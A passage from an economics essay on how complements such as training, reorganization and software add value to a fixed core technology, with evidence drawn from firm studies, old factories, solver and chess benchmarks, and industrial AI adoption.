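Computers earned a normal return over one year, but two to three times as much over four years or more. The published version, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), covers 527 firms and finds that the long-run contribution was up to five times the short-run one. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think that firms needed several years to retrain staff and change their procedures, so a one-year comparison includes the new computers but misses most of the benefit.

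The evidence for a gradual rise is weaker than this summary suggests. The three-year estimate is close to zero, and the seven-year estimate is too imprecise to rule out a normal return.

Errors in the records could also make the estimated return to computers rise over longer periods. Suppose the survey missed some of a firm's computers one year and counted them the next. The firm would seem to have bought computers and gained nothing from them. Over seven years, real purchases would be much larger than such errors, so the estimate would be closer to the truth. If errors caused the whole rise, computers had high returns from the start and the delay was only apparent.

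Brynjolfsson and Hitt answer that the estimates still rise over longer periods when they use a method that should remove random errors. But those estimates are 0.020 over one year, 0.034 over three, 0.019 over five and 0.036 over seven. They are good evidence that computers earned high returns, but not that the returns grew with time. Another method, which treats employment as a result of the firm's investment, does give a steady rise, from 0.009 to 0.044.

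Part of the high return reflects costs missing from the survey, which counted only hardware. A 1996 industry study found that software, staff and other running costs could add up to five times the cost of the hardware. When Brynjolfsson and Hitt allowed for these costs, and for computers the survey had probably missed, a dollar's worth of computing brought in about $1.20 in the short run and $1.80 in the long run. A normal return would be $1, so the extra 80 cents in the long run is a more reasonable estimate of what unrecorded reorganization might have added, though it depends on rough guesses about the missing costs.

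Another possibility is that innovative firms bought more computers and would have done well anyway. Brynjolfsson and Hitt checked this by adding research spending to the analysis. The estimated return to research did not rise over longer periods, which suggests the pattern has something to do with computers in particular.

Firms also gain when they take customers from each other, which adds nothing to national output. But when several banks install cash machines at the same time, competition passes most of the benefit to their customers, and that benefit does not appear in the banks' accounts. The firm-level returns could therefore be higher or lower than the return to the whole economy.

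These studies isolate the effect of complements better than the national accounts do. Firms in the same industry and years could buy the same computers at the same prices, so general progress in chips cannot explain why some gained more than others. But all the firms kept buying newer machines, and nobody measured what a 1987 computer would have been worth to its owner by 1994 if no better one had come along.

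### Reorganizing around the computer

Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a wholesaler that installed a computer system to manage its inventory, then changed how it handled its goods. Its TFP grew by more than 9 per cent a quarter. The firm needed far less stock of each product, but its total inventory hardly fell because it started carrying more products. An economist who looked only at total inventory would have thought the system had achieved very little.

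Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt looked for this kind of combination in several hundred large American firms. In the mid-1990s, they asked managers about teamwork, training and how much workers could decide for themselves, then matched the answers to records of each firm's computers. Firms with more computers tended to have more skilled workers and to give them more say in their work. Computers also contributed more to output in firms organized this way.

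AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, a summary of a 1998 article by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, reports that firms with both computers and decentralized work were about 5 per cent more productive than firms with neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off.

If computers alone brought a firm no gain, reorganizing around the ones it already owned would be worth at least 5 per cent. That would directly measure a complement's value with the core technology held constant. But the figure comes from comparing different firms, so it may partly reflect good management, since a good manager might both buy computers and trust the staff. Earlier studies suggested that lasting differences between firms could account for up to half of the apparent benefit of computers. The survey also measured organization only once, so it can't show whether productivity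 rose after a firm decentralized.

Reorganization can cost far more than the machines. Bresnahan and the economist Shane Greenstein studied how American businesses moved from mainframes to networks of smaller computers around 1990. The new hardware was cheaper for many jobs, but users had to rewrite their programs and rethink the procedures that depended on them. Businesses with large, complicated systems often had the most to gain from the change. Many of them still moved late, because they had the most to rewrite and, like the millers who had put their money into dams, already had something that worked.

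If software and running costs come to $5 for every $1 of hardware, as the 1996 industry study suggests, even free hardware would cut the total cost by only a sixth. Cheaper programming could save much more. A firm's decision to computerize might therefore be affected less by hardware ceasing to improve than by a change in the other costs.

### Inferring hidden assets from share prices

Intangible capital is mostly missing from firms' accounts, but investors have a reason to pay for it if it raises future profits. Economists can therefore look for these hidden assets in the gap between a firm's market value and the cost of its recorded assets.

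The usual starting point is to treat a firm's market value *M* as the sum of its assets, each multiplied by a price:

$$M = \lambda_1 K_1 + \lambda_2 K_2 + \dots$$

Each *K* is the recorded value of one kind of asset, such as buildings or computers, and each *λ* is the market value associated with a dollar of that asset. Economists can estimate the *λ*s by regression, using data on many firms. If the accounts recorded everything and firms could expand at no extra cost, every *λ* would be 1.

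Two hypothetical firms each own $100 million of recorded assets. One owns only buildings, and investors value it at $100 million. The other owns $90 million of buildings and $10 million of computers, and investors value it at $210 million. If the buildings are worth what they cost, the computers are associated with $120 million of market value, or $12 per dollar of computers. Nobody would pay $12 for a dollar's worth of computers, so the other $11 must reflect something that tends to accompany them.

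Brynjolfsson, Hitt and the economist Shinkyu Yang found about this ratio in real firms. They estimated $11.80 of market value for each dollar of computer capital, with a standard error of about $4, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $4 to $20. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later used this estimate to study productivity.

A firm should keep investing in training and new procedures until the last dollar spent adds only a dollar of value. If firms do this, the extra $11 implied by a ratio of 12 would roughly equal what the hidden assets cost to build. The ratio would therefore be much better evidence of how much complementary investment computers needed than of how far the benefits exceeded the cost.

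The extra value could also have other sources. A dominant retailer might earn large profits because it has few competitors, and spend some of those profits on computers. Investors would value the company for its profits, but the regression would attribute the extra value to the computers. Unusually able managers could have the same effect. Some of the premium may come from the difficulty of expanding quickly, since investors will pay more for a computer network that already works than for its parts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count this part of the premium with the hidden assets because their method can't separate the two.

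Their estimates for research spending show how much such choices matter. In data on American listed companies from 1961 to 2017, each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with $2.89 of market value. The figure fell to $1.85 when they controlled for lasting differences between firms and for accumulated spending on sales and administration, which eliminated more than half of the premium above $1.

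Investors can also be wrong about what a firm is worth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the research estimate for each year, it varied considerably, roughly in line with overall share prices. The hidden assets are unlikely to have risen and fallen that quickly. Investors may also value a firm highly for complements it has not built yet, or for better computers it expects to buy.

### The productivity J-curve

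If firms do build hidden assets on this scale, productivity statistics will understate growth while firms are building them and overstate it when they stop. Suppose ten bakers make 1,000 loaves a day. For a year, two of them stop baking and work out recipes for a new mixer, so output falls to 800 loaves. Measured productivity drops by 20 per cent, although the two bakers are producing something useful. The next year all ten go back to baking, and the recipes raise output to 1,050. Measured productivity jumps by 31 per cent, mostly because the bakery has stopped investing in recipes.

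Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips below its true level and later climbs above it. It dips while the bakery is developing recipes that the statistics don't count as output, and climbs when the bakery uses those recipes, which the statistics don't count as an input either. The slump in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model partly reflects the same kind of uncounted investment, since the workers who leave production are making components of lasting value.

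In a 2022 talk on his work with Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Syverson reduced the size of the error to a short formula. Let *η* be intangible investment's share of total output, which includes both the output that statisticians measure and the investment they miss. Total output then grows at the weighted average

$$g_{Y^*} = (1-\eta)\,g_Y + \eta\, g_I$$

where *g_Y* is the growth of measured output and *g_I* is the growth of intangible investment. To get true TFP growth, we subtract the contributions of labour, ordinary capital and intangible capital. Syverson assumes that the two kinds of capital grow at the same rate, *g_K*. If labour receives a share *s_L* of measured output, it receives (1−*η*)*s_L* of total output, and capital of both kinds receives the rest:

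$$g_{A^*} = (1-\eta)\,g_Y + \eta\, g_I - \left[1-(1-\eta)s_L\right]g_K - (1-\eta)s_L\, g_L$$

Official TFP growth leaves out intangibles altogether:

$$g_A = g_Y - (1-s_L)\,g_K - s_L\, g_L$$

Multiplying this by (1−*η*) and subtracting it from the equation for true growth removes output and labour, which leaves

$$g_{A^*} = (1-\eta)\,g_A + \eta\,(g_I - g_K)$$

Suppose intangible investment is 5 per cent of total output, measured TFP grows by 1 per cent a year and capital grows by 4 per cent. If intangible investment is growing by 20 per cent a year, true TFP growth is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (20 − 4), or 1.75 per cent. If intangible investment has stopped growing, true TFP growth is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (0 − 4), or 0.75 per cent. The measured rate of 1 per cent would be correct only if intangible investment were growing by 5 per cent a year.

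The formula also shows that an economy can have a great deal of hidden capital and still have accurate growth figures. When investment in hidden capital grows at about the same rate as the stock of it, the missing output and the missing input roughly cancel out.

### When investment in complements tapers off

As users run out of worthwhile complementary investments while the core technology is at a standstill, people who had been training colleagues or redesigning procedures return to work that statisticians count. Measured productivity could therefore look strong.

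For example, suppose true TFP growth stays at 1.75 per cent while the growth of intangible investment falls from 20 per cent a year to zero. Measured TFP growth would rise from 1 per cent to about 2.05 per cent. The only change would be that firms had stopped increasing their intangible investment, but an economist could mistake the rise for an acceleration in true TFP growth.

The error would be larger if firms cut intangible investment. If measured growth were 1 per cent and intangible investment shrank by 20 per cent a year, the formula would give true growth of −0.25 per cent. This could not last long, because *η* would shrink too, and intangible capital would stop growing as fast as ordinary capital.

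In the invented example of a fixed core, users close a tenth of the remaining gap each year, so the amount they build shrinks by a tenth every year from the start. If statisticians missed all of these complements, official figures would overstate productivity growth for as long as the core stayed fixed. The gains in value would be real, but some would be a return on earlier work that people had paid for and statisticians had not counted.

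If a standstill led firms to build complements they had put off, measured productivity would instead suffer while they did so. Poor productivity figures in the first few years would then be weak evidence that the technology could not become more valuable.

Economists could tell these cases apart more easily if they measured the investment directly, for example by asking firms how many hours their staff spent on training and redesign. If those hours fell while productivity rose, that would suggest firms were benefiting from earlier investment.

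### Fifty years of American computing

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to the United States. In the published version of their paper, they estimate that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official level after allowing for intangibles related to computer hardware and software. This gap built up over about fifty years, an average of roughly 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

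In the figures Syverson presented, counting software-related intangibles raised the level of total factor productivity in 2016 by 12.4 per cent, and counting hardware-related ones raised it by 3.7 per cent. Firms had been increasing their software investment quickly for decades, so the intangible output left out of the statistics was usually larger than the intangible input left out.

Research spending made almost no difference, although Syverson estimated that each dollar spent was accompanied by perhaps a dollar of intangible capital. Firms have increased their research spending steadily for decades, so the two errors nearly cancel.

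The size of the computer adjustment depends heavily on the market value assumed for each dollar of hardware or software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual firms' computer spending, so they used a round figure of $10 from the earlier work with Hitt and Yang, which implies $9 of intangibles per dollar. The error in growth is roughly proportional to the value of these intangibles. If the true market value were $4, near the bottom of the plausible range, the adjustment would shrink to about a third of its size, or 5 per cent. At $2 it would be less than 2 per cent.

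They also assumed that the ratio stayed constant for half a century. A dollar bought far more computing power in 2017 than in 1970, and it isn't obvious that each dollar required the same amount of training and reorganization. The result also changed during the research. The 2018 draft, which used the same $10, put TFP 22 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017.

Hidden investment does not explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004, because adjusting for it makes the slowdown larger by almost half a point. In the draft, official TFP growth fell from 1.63 per cent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 per cent in 2005–17, while adjusted growth fell from 2.53 to 0.85 per cent. To explain the slowdown, unmeasured growth would have had to be larger after 2004 than before, but firms were building software-related intangibles fastest in the late 1990s. Syverson reported in 2022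 that the adjustment still made the slowdown larger in data up to 2018. This result also assumes that each dollar of computing needed the same amount of hidden investment throughout, and would change if that amount had risen greatly after 2004.

Syverson also made a rough calculation for AI in Australia, where a market research firm expected spending of $1.9 billion in 2022 and growth of 24 per cent a year. If each dollar came with another $5 of intangibles, the missing output would be about 0.4 per cent of GDP. If capital grew by 4 per cent a year, as in the earlier example, his formula implies that measured annual productivity growth would be too low by less than 0.1 percentage points. AI spending has grown greatly since then, so the error could now be larger.

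The J-curve is a theory about measurement, and it applies whether or not the core is improving. Chips improved throughout the fifty years, so the 15.9 per cent includes complements that firms built only because they could buy better computers. We cannot use that figure to estimate how much value users would have added to the computers of 1990 if chips had stopped improving then.

Hardware had already reached the later part of the curve by 2016. Firms were increasing their hardware investment more slowly than before, and the draft estimates that this led official figures to overstate annual TFP growth by about 0.2 percentage points. Chips were still improving at the time, so the shift from understating growth to overstating it requires only a slowdown in investment.

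## Old factories and old computers whose equipment was held fixed

A few factories have run the same equipment for a decade or more, and a few researchers have run new programs on old computers. These cases are closer to a technology that has stopped improving than British steam power was between 1800 and 1830, when its price stayed flat but the best engines improved. Each case covers a single plant or one kind of program, so they are better evidence that value can keep growing than of how much it would grow across an economy.

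### The Horndal effect

In the mid-1930s, the owners of a steelworks at Horndal, in central Sweden, more or less stopped investing in it. For about 15 years they paid only for minor repairs and replacing what broke. According to Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't*, output per worker still rose by about 2 per cent a year, or about 35 per cent in total. The economist Erik Lundberg, who first described the case, called this increase "pure productivity".

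In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow used Horndal as evidence that workers learn from experience. If Arrow was right, the whole 35 per cent came from workers' skill, a complement to the unchanged machines. Later research made this less certain. Hendel and Spiegel (2013), in *Small steps for workers, a giant leap for productivity*, report that Mats Genberg, who re-examined the steelworks in 1992, credited minor alterations to the equipment, changes in organization and greater effort by workers.

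Only the changes in organization clearly count as a complement. Minor alterations improve the core a little, even if the owner doesn't record them as investment. Extra effort raises output without making the machines more useful, and it can't increase indefinitely. Without a breakdown of the 2 per cent a year by cause, it is best treated as an upper limit on what skill and organization added at Horndal.

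### Two looms or three

David (1973), in *The Horndal effect in Lowell, 1834–1856*, described a similar rise in cotton textiles at Lowell, Massachusetts, and also attributed it to experience. William Lazonick and Thomas Brush replied in 1985 that the cause was a change in relations between managers and workers, which affected how hard people worked.

Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, offers a third explanation. In 1842, Lowell firms began assigning each weaver three looms instead of two. Until then, most weavers had been young women from New England farms who stayed only for a while. Afterwards, firms hired more local residents, including Irish immigrants and people who could not read. Literate workers learned the job faster, but local people stayed longer, so firms had more time to benefit from their training. Bessen finds that the change would have been unprofitable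 before 1842.

Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, sets out how a weaver's skill affects the output of an unchanged loom. A loom stops whenever its yarn runs out or a thread breaks, and stays idle until the weaver has dealt with the problem. With only one kind of stoppage, his model reduces to

$$u = \frac{M}{M + T + I}$$

where *u* is the share of time the loom is running, *M* is how long it runs between stops, *T* is how long the weaver takes to restart it, and *I* is how long it waits while she is busy elsewhere.

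Suppose a loom runs for 5 minutes between stops and a new weaver takes 5 minutes to restart it. She can tend two looms in turn, and each runs half the time. If practice halves her restart time, she can tend three looms without leaving any waiting, and each runs two-thirds of the time, so her output doubles. Real beginners could be much worse. Bessen says a new weaver might keep a loom running only 20 per cent of the time.

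The third loom alone could have raised output per weaver by up to 50 per cent. Averaged over the 22 years from 1834 to 1856, that is about 1.9 per cent a year, almost exactly the Horndal rate. Anyone who compared only the first and last years could therefore mistake a single change in 1842 for two decades of steady learning.

Bessen's account still supports the view that complements can add a lot of value to a fixed core. The skill to run three looms was valuable before 1842, but no firm could profit from teaching it while weavers left so soon. He finds that over the whole nineteenth century, the major weaving inventions saved only modestly more labour than capital when mills first adopted them. Much of the further saving in labour came from what weavers learned afterwards.

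### Investment that nobody recorded

During the Second World War, American shipyards built standard freighters called Liberty ships faster and faster, and economists attributed the improvement to learning. Peter Thompson showed in 2001 that a large part of it came from heavy investment that earlier studies had not measured. Ship quality also fell, with hulls fracturing more often as the yards became faster and more productive, so counting ships per worker overstates the gain.

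It can also be hard to tell a better machine from a better way of using it. Samuel Hollander's 1965 book on DuPont's rayon plants traced much of the fall in their costs to minor technical changes rather than major inventions. But enough minor changes to a machine make it a better machine, so rayon is good evidence that a core can improve a great deal without a new design, and weaker evidence about complements.

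### The same furnace for twelve years

Hendel and Spiegel's own study has much better records than these older cases. They followed a steel plant that used the same electric furnace from January 1997 to September 2008. The plant ran around the clock, melting scrap in batches that took about an hour each and casting it into billets, which are bars for further rolling. Billets hardly vary, so Hendel and Spiegel could measure output in tons without worrying about changes in quality or price.

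| | 1997 | 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the time the plant was running | 78% | 96% | +22.5% |
| Batches per full day of running | 17.3 | 23.7 | +37% |
| Tons per batch | 23.6 | 26.9 | +14% |
| Tons per day | 321 | 613 | +91% |

The owner did spend about $25 million on upgrades, including new transformers, and introduced bonuses for the workers in 2001. Hendel and Spiegel looked for jumps in output after each upgrade or change to the bonuses. The upgrades explained 15 per cent of the increase and the bonuses 18 per cent. The remaining two-thirds, equal to growth of 4.1 per cent a year, had no visible cause. If we instead measure output by its value at constant prices, after subtracting materials and energy, the unexplained growth is 3.1 per cent a year.

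Managers thought it came from trial and error. A longer electric arc melts the scrap faster but wears out the furnace lining sooner. A larger load of scrap gives more steel per batch but is more likely to break an electrode, which stops the furnace. The best choice for each setting depends on the other settings and differs between plants with identical equipment, so finding it can take years. The chief executive did not regard any of this as invention, telling the researchers, "In the steel industry you cannot invent anything." An early attempt to improve how the furnace was loaded had ended in an accident.

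Hendel and Spiegel also tested whether productivity depended on how much steel the plant had already made, as the usual theory of learning by doing predicts. They found that it did not once they allowed for a steady trend over time. This supports the managers' view that the gains came from deliberate experiments, but the test is weak because total past output also rose almost steadily, which makes its effect hard to separate from the trend.

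The unexplained two-thirds may include some delayed benefits of the upgrades. If workers needed a year to learn how to use a new transformer, output would rise gradually, and a method based on jumps in output would miss the increase. The plant may also have been catching up with better-run ones. It had changed hands a few years before 1997, after a period of poor relations between managers and workers, and in 1997 it was still idle for more than a fifth of the time.

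Running time, one of the three sources of growth, was nearly exhausted by 2008, because a plant that already runs 96 per cent of the time can gain only another 4 per cent by running more. Most of the improvement in running time came before 2002, while tons per batch rose mainly after 2003. Total output therefore kept growing partly because the managers found something new to improve as running time approached its limit.

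Hendel and Spiegel describe other cases in which output or quality improved at very different speeds. At India's largest rail mill, output per shift rose by 28 per cent between 2000 and 2003, and over half of the gain came from training workers to avoid mistakes and breakdowns. Heathrow's runway capacity grew by 14 per cent during the 1990s with no change to the runway system, although experts had thought there was no room for more flights. At a car plant, defects per vehicle fell by more than 80 per cent in the first eight weeks of production.

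### New logic programs on a 1999 computer

Anyone with an old computer can try a new program on it, whereas the Horndal years can't be rerun with different workers. The computer is the core and the program is the complement, much like the software that companies build around an AI model.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this with programs for a standard problem in logic. Such a program reads a long formula made of true-or-false statements and looks for a way to assign true or false to each statement that makes the whole formula true, or proves that there is none. Engineers use these programs for tasks such as finding errors in chip designs.

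Fichte and colleagues gave 200 problems to three older programs and three newer ones. They ran each program on a PC from 1999 and on a server from 2019, with 15 minutes for each problem. The table shows the average number solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Programs from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Programs from 2016–19 | 94 | 191 |

On the 1999 computer, the newer programs solved 78 per cent more problems, or about 3 per cent more for each year between the two groups. New software alone added 41 solved problems and new hardware alone added 27. Together they added 138, about twice the sum of their separate effects, much as in the invented square-root example.

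The result depends somewhat on how we count. If we count a problem as solved when at least one program in the group can solve it, new software alone or new hardware alone raises the total from 87 to 124, and both together raise it to 198.

Much of the later software also suits later machines. A program called MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition for such solvers and solved the most problems on the 2019 server, 195. On the 1999 PC it solved only 77, while an older program called Glucose solved 106. Fichte and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suspect that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it to modern hardware. If computers had stopped improving in 1999, programmers would presumably have tuned their software to the machines of that time, and might have done better than these tests suggest.

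The gains also depended on one big idea from the late 1990s, when programmers began writing solvers that record the cause of each dead end to avoid repeating it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written programs with and without this feature in the same plain style, so they are easy to compare. On the 1999 PC, his versions without it solved between 4 and 15 problems, and the versions with it solved 31. All three of the older programs in the main test already had this feature, so the 78 per cent measures only the refinements that came later.

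### Twenty years of optimization software

Companies use optimization programs to find the cheapest or most profitable plan that respects a set of limits. In a linear program, such as a recipe for blending oils at a refinery, the quantities can take any value. In a mixed-integer program, some must be whole numbers, such as the number of crews an airline assigns to a flight, which can't include half a crew. Mixed-integer programs are usually much harder to solve.

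Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran the best commercial solvers from the start and end of that period on the same modern computer. On problems that both could solve, the newer solvers were about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs. These speedups work out at 12 and 22 per cent a year.

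To measure the hardware separately, Koch and colleagues timed a part of one solver that had apparently not changed in two decades. It took an average of 1,146 seconds on an old PC and 56 seconds on a new one, according to their slides on the study, so the hardware had become about 20 times faster, or 16 per cent a year. The new machine was only about 10 times faster when it was also running other work.

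These averages exclude the problems that only the newer solvers could solve. None of the old solvers could solve 149 of 240 recent mixed-integer problems, even with a full day on the modern computer. The new solvers solved these in an average of 104 seconds. Even faster hardware would not have helped the old solvers much, because they usually finished fairly quickly or not at all, and very few problems took them between two hours and a day.

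That makes a single figure for progress rather arbitrary. Koch and colleagues show that counting each failure as taking the maximum time allowed would give a speed-up on the 240 problems of 37 times with a one-hour limit and 335 times with a 24-hour limit. They prefer to report the factor of 50 and the number of newly solvable problems separately.

Even the factor of 50 includes some gain from adapting the software to better computers, which would not have appeared on a computer from 2001. The new solvers could use up to eight processing cores at once, while the old mixed-integer solvers could use only one. The old solvers also could not use the larger memory of modern machines. Developers had also tuned the new solvers to well-known test problems, so the factor probably overstates their advantage on other problems.

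Progress was slower than before, at least in linear programming. An earlier study that Koch and colleagues cite found that linear programming software became about 1,000 times faster between 1987 and 2001. Over the following two decades, it became 9 times faster. Gurobi (2017), which sells one of the leading solvers, said in a presentation that the algorithms had improved little since 2004 and that practitioners considered linear programming solved. One mixed-integer solver became about 12 times faster between 1997 and 2002 and less than 5 times faster over the next ten years. The comparisons use different sets of problems, so the size of the slowdown is approximate.

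Koch and colleagues found that each new idea was helping a smaller share of problems, but they still saw significant improvements with every release in 2020.

### Modern chess on Kasparov's computers

In 1997, the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, using 480 specialized chess chips. Home computers running ordinary chess programs did not reach Kasparov's level until about 2006. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimates that a home computer from 1994 would have played at his level if it had run Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016.

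Hippke revised this estimate a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021). Better data on how fast Stockfish ran on old processors moved the date from 1994 to 1997, which still puts the software gain at about ten years of combined progress. Hippke simulated old computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine per move, so the estimate ignores some difficulties of real ones, such as their small memories. He also thought that adapting Stockfish to the old processors could make it run several times faster.

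Better software and better hardware both bring smaller gains as a chess program gets stronger. Halving the number of positions Stockfish examined per move lowered its rating by 14 points when it started from about 17 million positions, but by 335 points when it started from 8,500. These ratings use the Elo scale, the standard system for chess players, on which a player with a 14-point advantage can expect to score about 52 per cent and one with a 335-point advantage about 87 per cent.

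*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) describes the opposite test. The 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much computing power as the 2021 version to play equally well. Good home processors became about 8 times faster over the same period. These gains are equivalent to about 54 per cent a year for software and 30 per cent a year for hardware. Hippke attributes 50 to 70 per cent of the improvement in play to software, but he tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less.

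The AI researcher Paul Christiano had asked for such tests in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021), to separate software that is simply better from software that is better suited to big computers. A test on an old machine measures mostly the first kind of progress, while a test on a new machine includes both. If computers stopped improving, the test on the old machine would be more relevant, because there would be no bigger computers to adapt to.

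Christiano also pointed out that people had used large computers to produce some of the knowledge in modern chess programs, by having them play enormous numbers of games and work out every ending with a few pieces left. Since 2020, Stockfish has also used a small neural network to judge positions, and training such a network takes far more computing than using it. Programmers test even ordinary changes to the program in thousands of fast games. A 1997 computer might be able to run the finished program, but programmers who had only 1997 computers would have taken much longer to write it.

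In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Charles Leiserson and colleagues describe a speedup that depended less on faster machines elsewhere. They took a simple program for multiplying two large tables of numbers and rewrote it in stages for a single computer, until it ran many thousands of times faster. Much of the gain came from using features the chip already had, such as several cores and instructions that handle many numbers at once. But programmers who use ready-made routines for this task already get most of that speed, so the example shows how inefficient a simple program can be rather than how fast software improves.

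### When general-purpose chips slowed down

Ordinary computers have general-purpose processors, which can run any program reasonably well. When these processors were improving quickly, a company could make its software faster just by waiting for the next one. Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argued in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021) that their slower improvement gave some users a reason to switch to specialized chips, such as graphics processors and chips for AI.

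Suppose a specialized chip does one job 10 times faster than a general-purpose chip but costs a lot to design. If general-purpose chips improve by 50 per cent a year, they catch up in less than six years. At 10 per cent a year they need about 24 years, which leaves much more time to recover the design cost.

Thompson and Spanuth worried about the users who still rely on general-purpose chips. Each group that moves to its own chip stops helping to pay for better general-purpose ones, which then improve even more slowly. This reverses Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's loop between makers and users. Nuclear physicists and video game players once benefited from the same improvements in processors, but a chip designed for AI may do little for an accountant's spreadsheet.

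Optimization software had trouble using graphics processors, and as of 2020 none of the leading solvers ran on them, according to Koch and colleagues. Graphics processors work best on tables with few zeros, but the tables in optimization problems are mostly zeros, which solvers skip to save time. Ordinary processors had also become less helpful, because their extra cores let a solver examine more possible plans at once, while programmers were mainly trying to reduce the number of plans it had to examine.

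Programmers eventually found ways to use some of the new hardware. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that solvers are making increasingly effective use of graphics processors for linear programs. A slowdown in one core can therefore lead people to adapt their complements to a different core. We should expect the same if only one technology stops improving, and we should not credit all of the later gains to that technology.

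### Comparing the rates

The table gives the main results as average yearly rates. The software rates for optimization and chess come from tests on modern computers, so they are probably higher than they would be on a machine whose hardware had stayed the same.

| Case | Years | Gain per year | Signs of running out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horndal steelworks | about 1935–50 | 2% in output per worker | None reported |
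| Heathrow's runways | 1990s | 1.3% in capacity | Experts had already expected none |
| Indian rail mill | 2000–03 | 9% in output per shift | Too short to tell |
| Steel plant with one furnace | 1997–2008 | 5.7% in tons, of which 4.1% unexplained | Running time near its limit |
| Logic programs on a 1999 PC | about 2000–18 | 3% in problems solved | Newest program not the best on the old PC |
| Linear programming | 2001–20 | 12% in speed | Much slower than before 2001 |
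| Mixed-integer programming | 2001–20 | 22% in speed | New ideas help fewer problems |
| Stockfish chess program | 2013–21 | 54% in equivalent computing power | Extra computing power adds less at high levels |

The factory figures are closer to economic value than the software figures because they measure things that the plants produced, so software does not necessarily add value ten times faster than factory workers do. A delivery company that plans its routes every night gains almost nothing when the calculation takes one second instead of 50. It gains more if it can now plan the routes of all its lorries together, which the old program could not do, but even then its fuel bill may fall by only a few per cent.

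None of the longer factory studies ended because the gains had stopped. Horndal's 15 years ended with the period Lundberg studied, and Hendel and Spiegel stopped their analysis in September 2008 because the financial crisis then made it unprofitable to run the plant at full capacity. Such gains can therefore last 12 to 15 years, but we don't know how much longer they would have continued.

### Cases that people remember because they improved

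If a plant with old machines makes no progress, its owner will probably replace the machines or close the plant, and economists are unlikely to write about it. The plants that economists have studied may therefore have improved much more than most. The ideal test would be to choose a hundred plants in the year they stopped investing and follow all of them, including those that closed.

The same problem affects software. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that algorithms have stagnated in some fields and improved rapidly in others. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found more measured progress in linear programming, over the 21 years it examined, than in any related field its authors knew of. It also points out that the person who did the measuring ran the company Gurobi and had a reason to find large gains.

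Chess and logic programs have long records partly because enthusiasts have held regular competitions, and people tend to compete in fields where they can still improve. Sorting a list is much more common than playing chess, but programmers have known sorting methods close to the theoretical limit since the 1940s, so nearly all later gains in sorting speed have come from better machines.

Even a successful program can have parts that stop improving. Koch and colleagues measured hardware using code from CPLEX, one of the leading commercial solvers. On the same modern computer, the 2000 version of that code took 55.6 seconds on average and the 2019 version took 55.8.

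## What AI adoption shows so far

Most AI users get a better model within months, and nobody has used the same one for twelve years, as the steel plant Hendel and Spiegel studied did with its furnace. But in a few studies the tool changed little or not at all for half a year, and other studies show what limits the gains from AI.

### Factory AI before chatbots

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two US Census Bureau surveys to measure what AI did for manufacturers. One covers about 28,500 plants in 2021. The other records AI use in 2017 at about 55,000 firms, and the paper follows those firms' results from 2012 to 2021. The data predate chatbots, and the AI in these factories made predictions, such as which parts were faulty or when a machine would need repair.

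*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8 per cent of plants used any AI in 2021. Cost was the most common obstacle, mentioned by 43 per cent of managers, while 28 per cent saw no use for AI in their plant. Programmers have adopted newer AI tools much faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 70 per cent of developers using AI daily in 2026.

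Plants that used one standard deviation more AI (a typical difference between plants) had 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity, after allowing for size, industry, equipment and management. When McElheran and colleagues followed the same firms from 2012 to 2017, they found a loss of about 2 per cent.

These comparisons may understate the losses, because managers who expect AI to help are the most likely to buy it. McElheran and colleagues therefore looked at whether managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants whose managers did not name it used 0.08 standard deviations more AI and produced about 6 per cent less per worker. If AI caused all of that difference, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use would have about twelve times the effect. The same calculation for TFP, done in logarithms, gives a loss of about 44 per cent.

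This estimate applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on whether they already had the expertise, about 3 per cent of the sample. A plant with a lot to gain would have hired the experts anyway. These marginal adopters were also much less likely than the average plant to be highly digitized, so they probably had less data for the AI to learn from. The true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 65 per cent.

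AI may also not have caused the difference, since managers who see no lack of AI expertise may differ in other ways. But in workshops that make small batches to order, expertise made no clear difference to AI use or productivity, which supports McElheran and colleagues' interpretation.

They think the losses were mostly real, rather than the measurement error behind the productivity J-curve. AI led plants to hold more unfinished goods, install more robots and employ fewer people. Profits also fell, but this is weaker evidence because accounts treat investment in training and redesign as a cost.

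Most of the losses were at plants at least 25 years old. After adopting AI, these plants dropped some management practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. Using an earlier experiment on what such practices were worth to Indian manufacturers, McElheran and colleagues estimate that this explains about half of the TFP loss at older plants. The April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* put the share at one-third, so the estimate is rough. Adopting a new core technology can therefore lead a plant to lose complements it had built for its old equipment.

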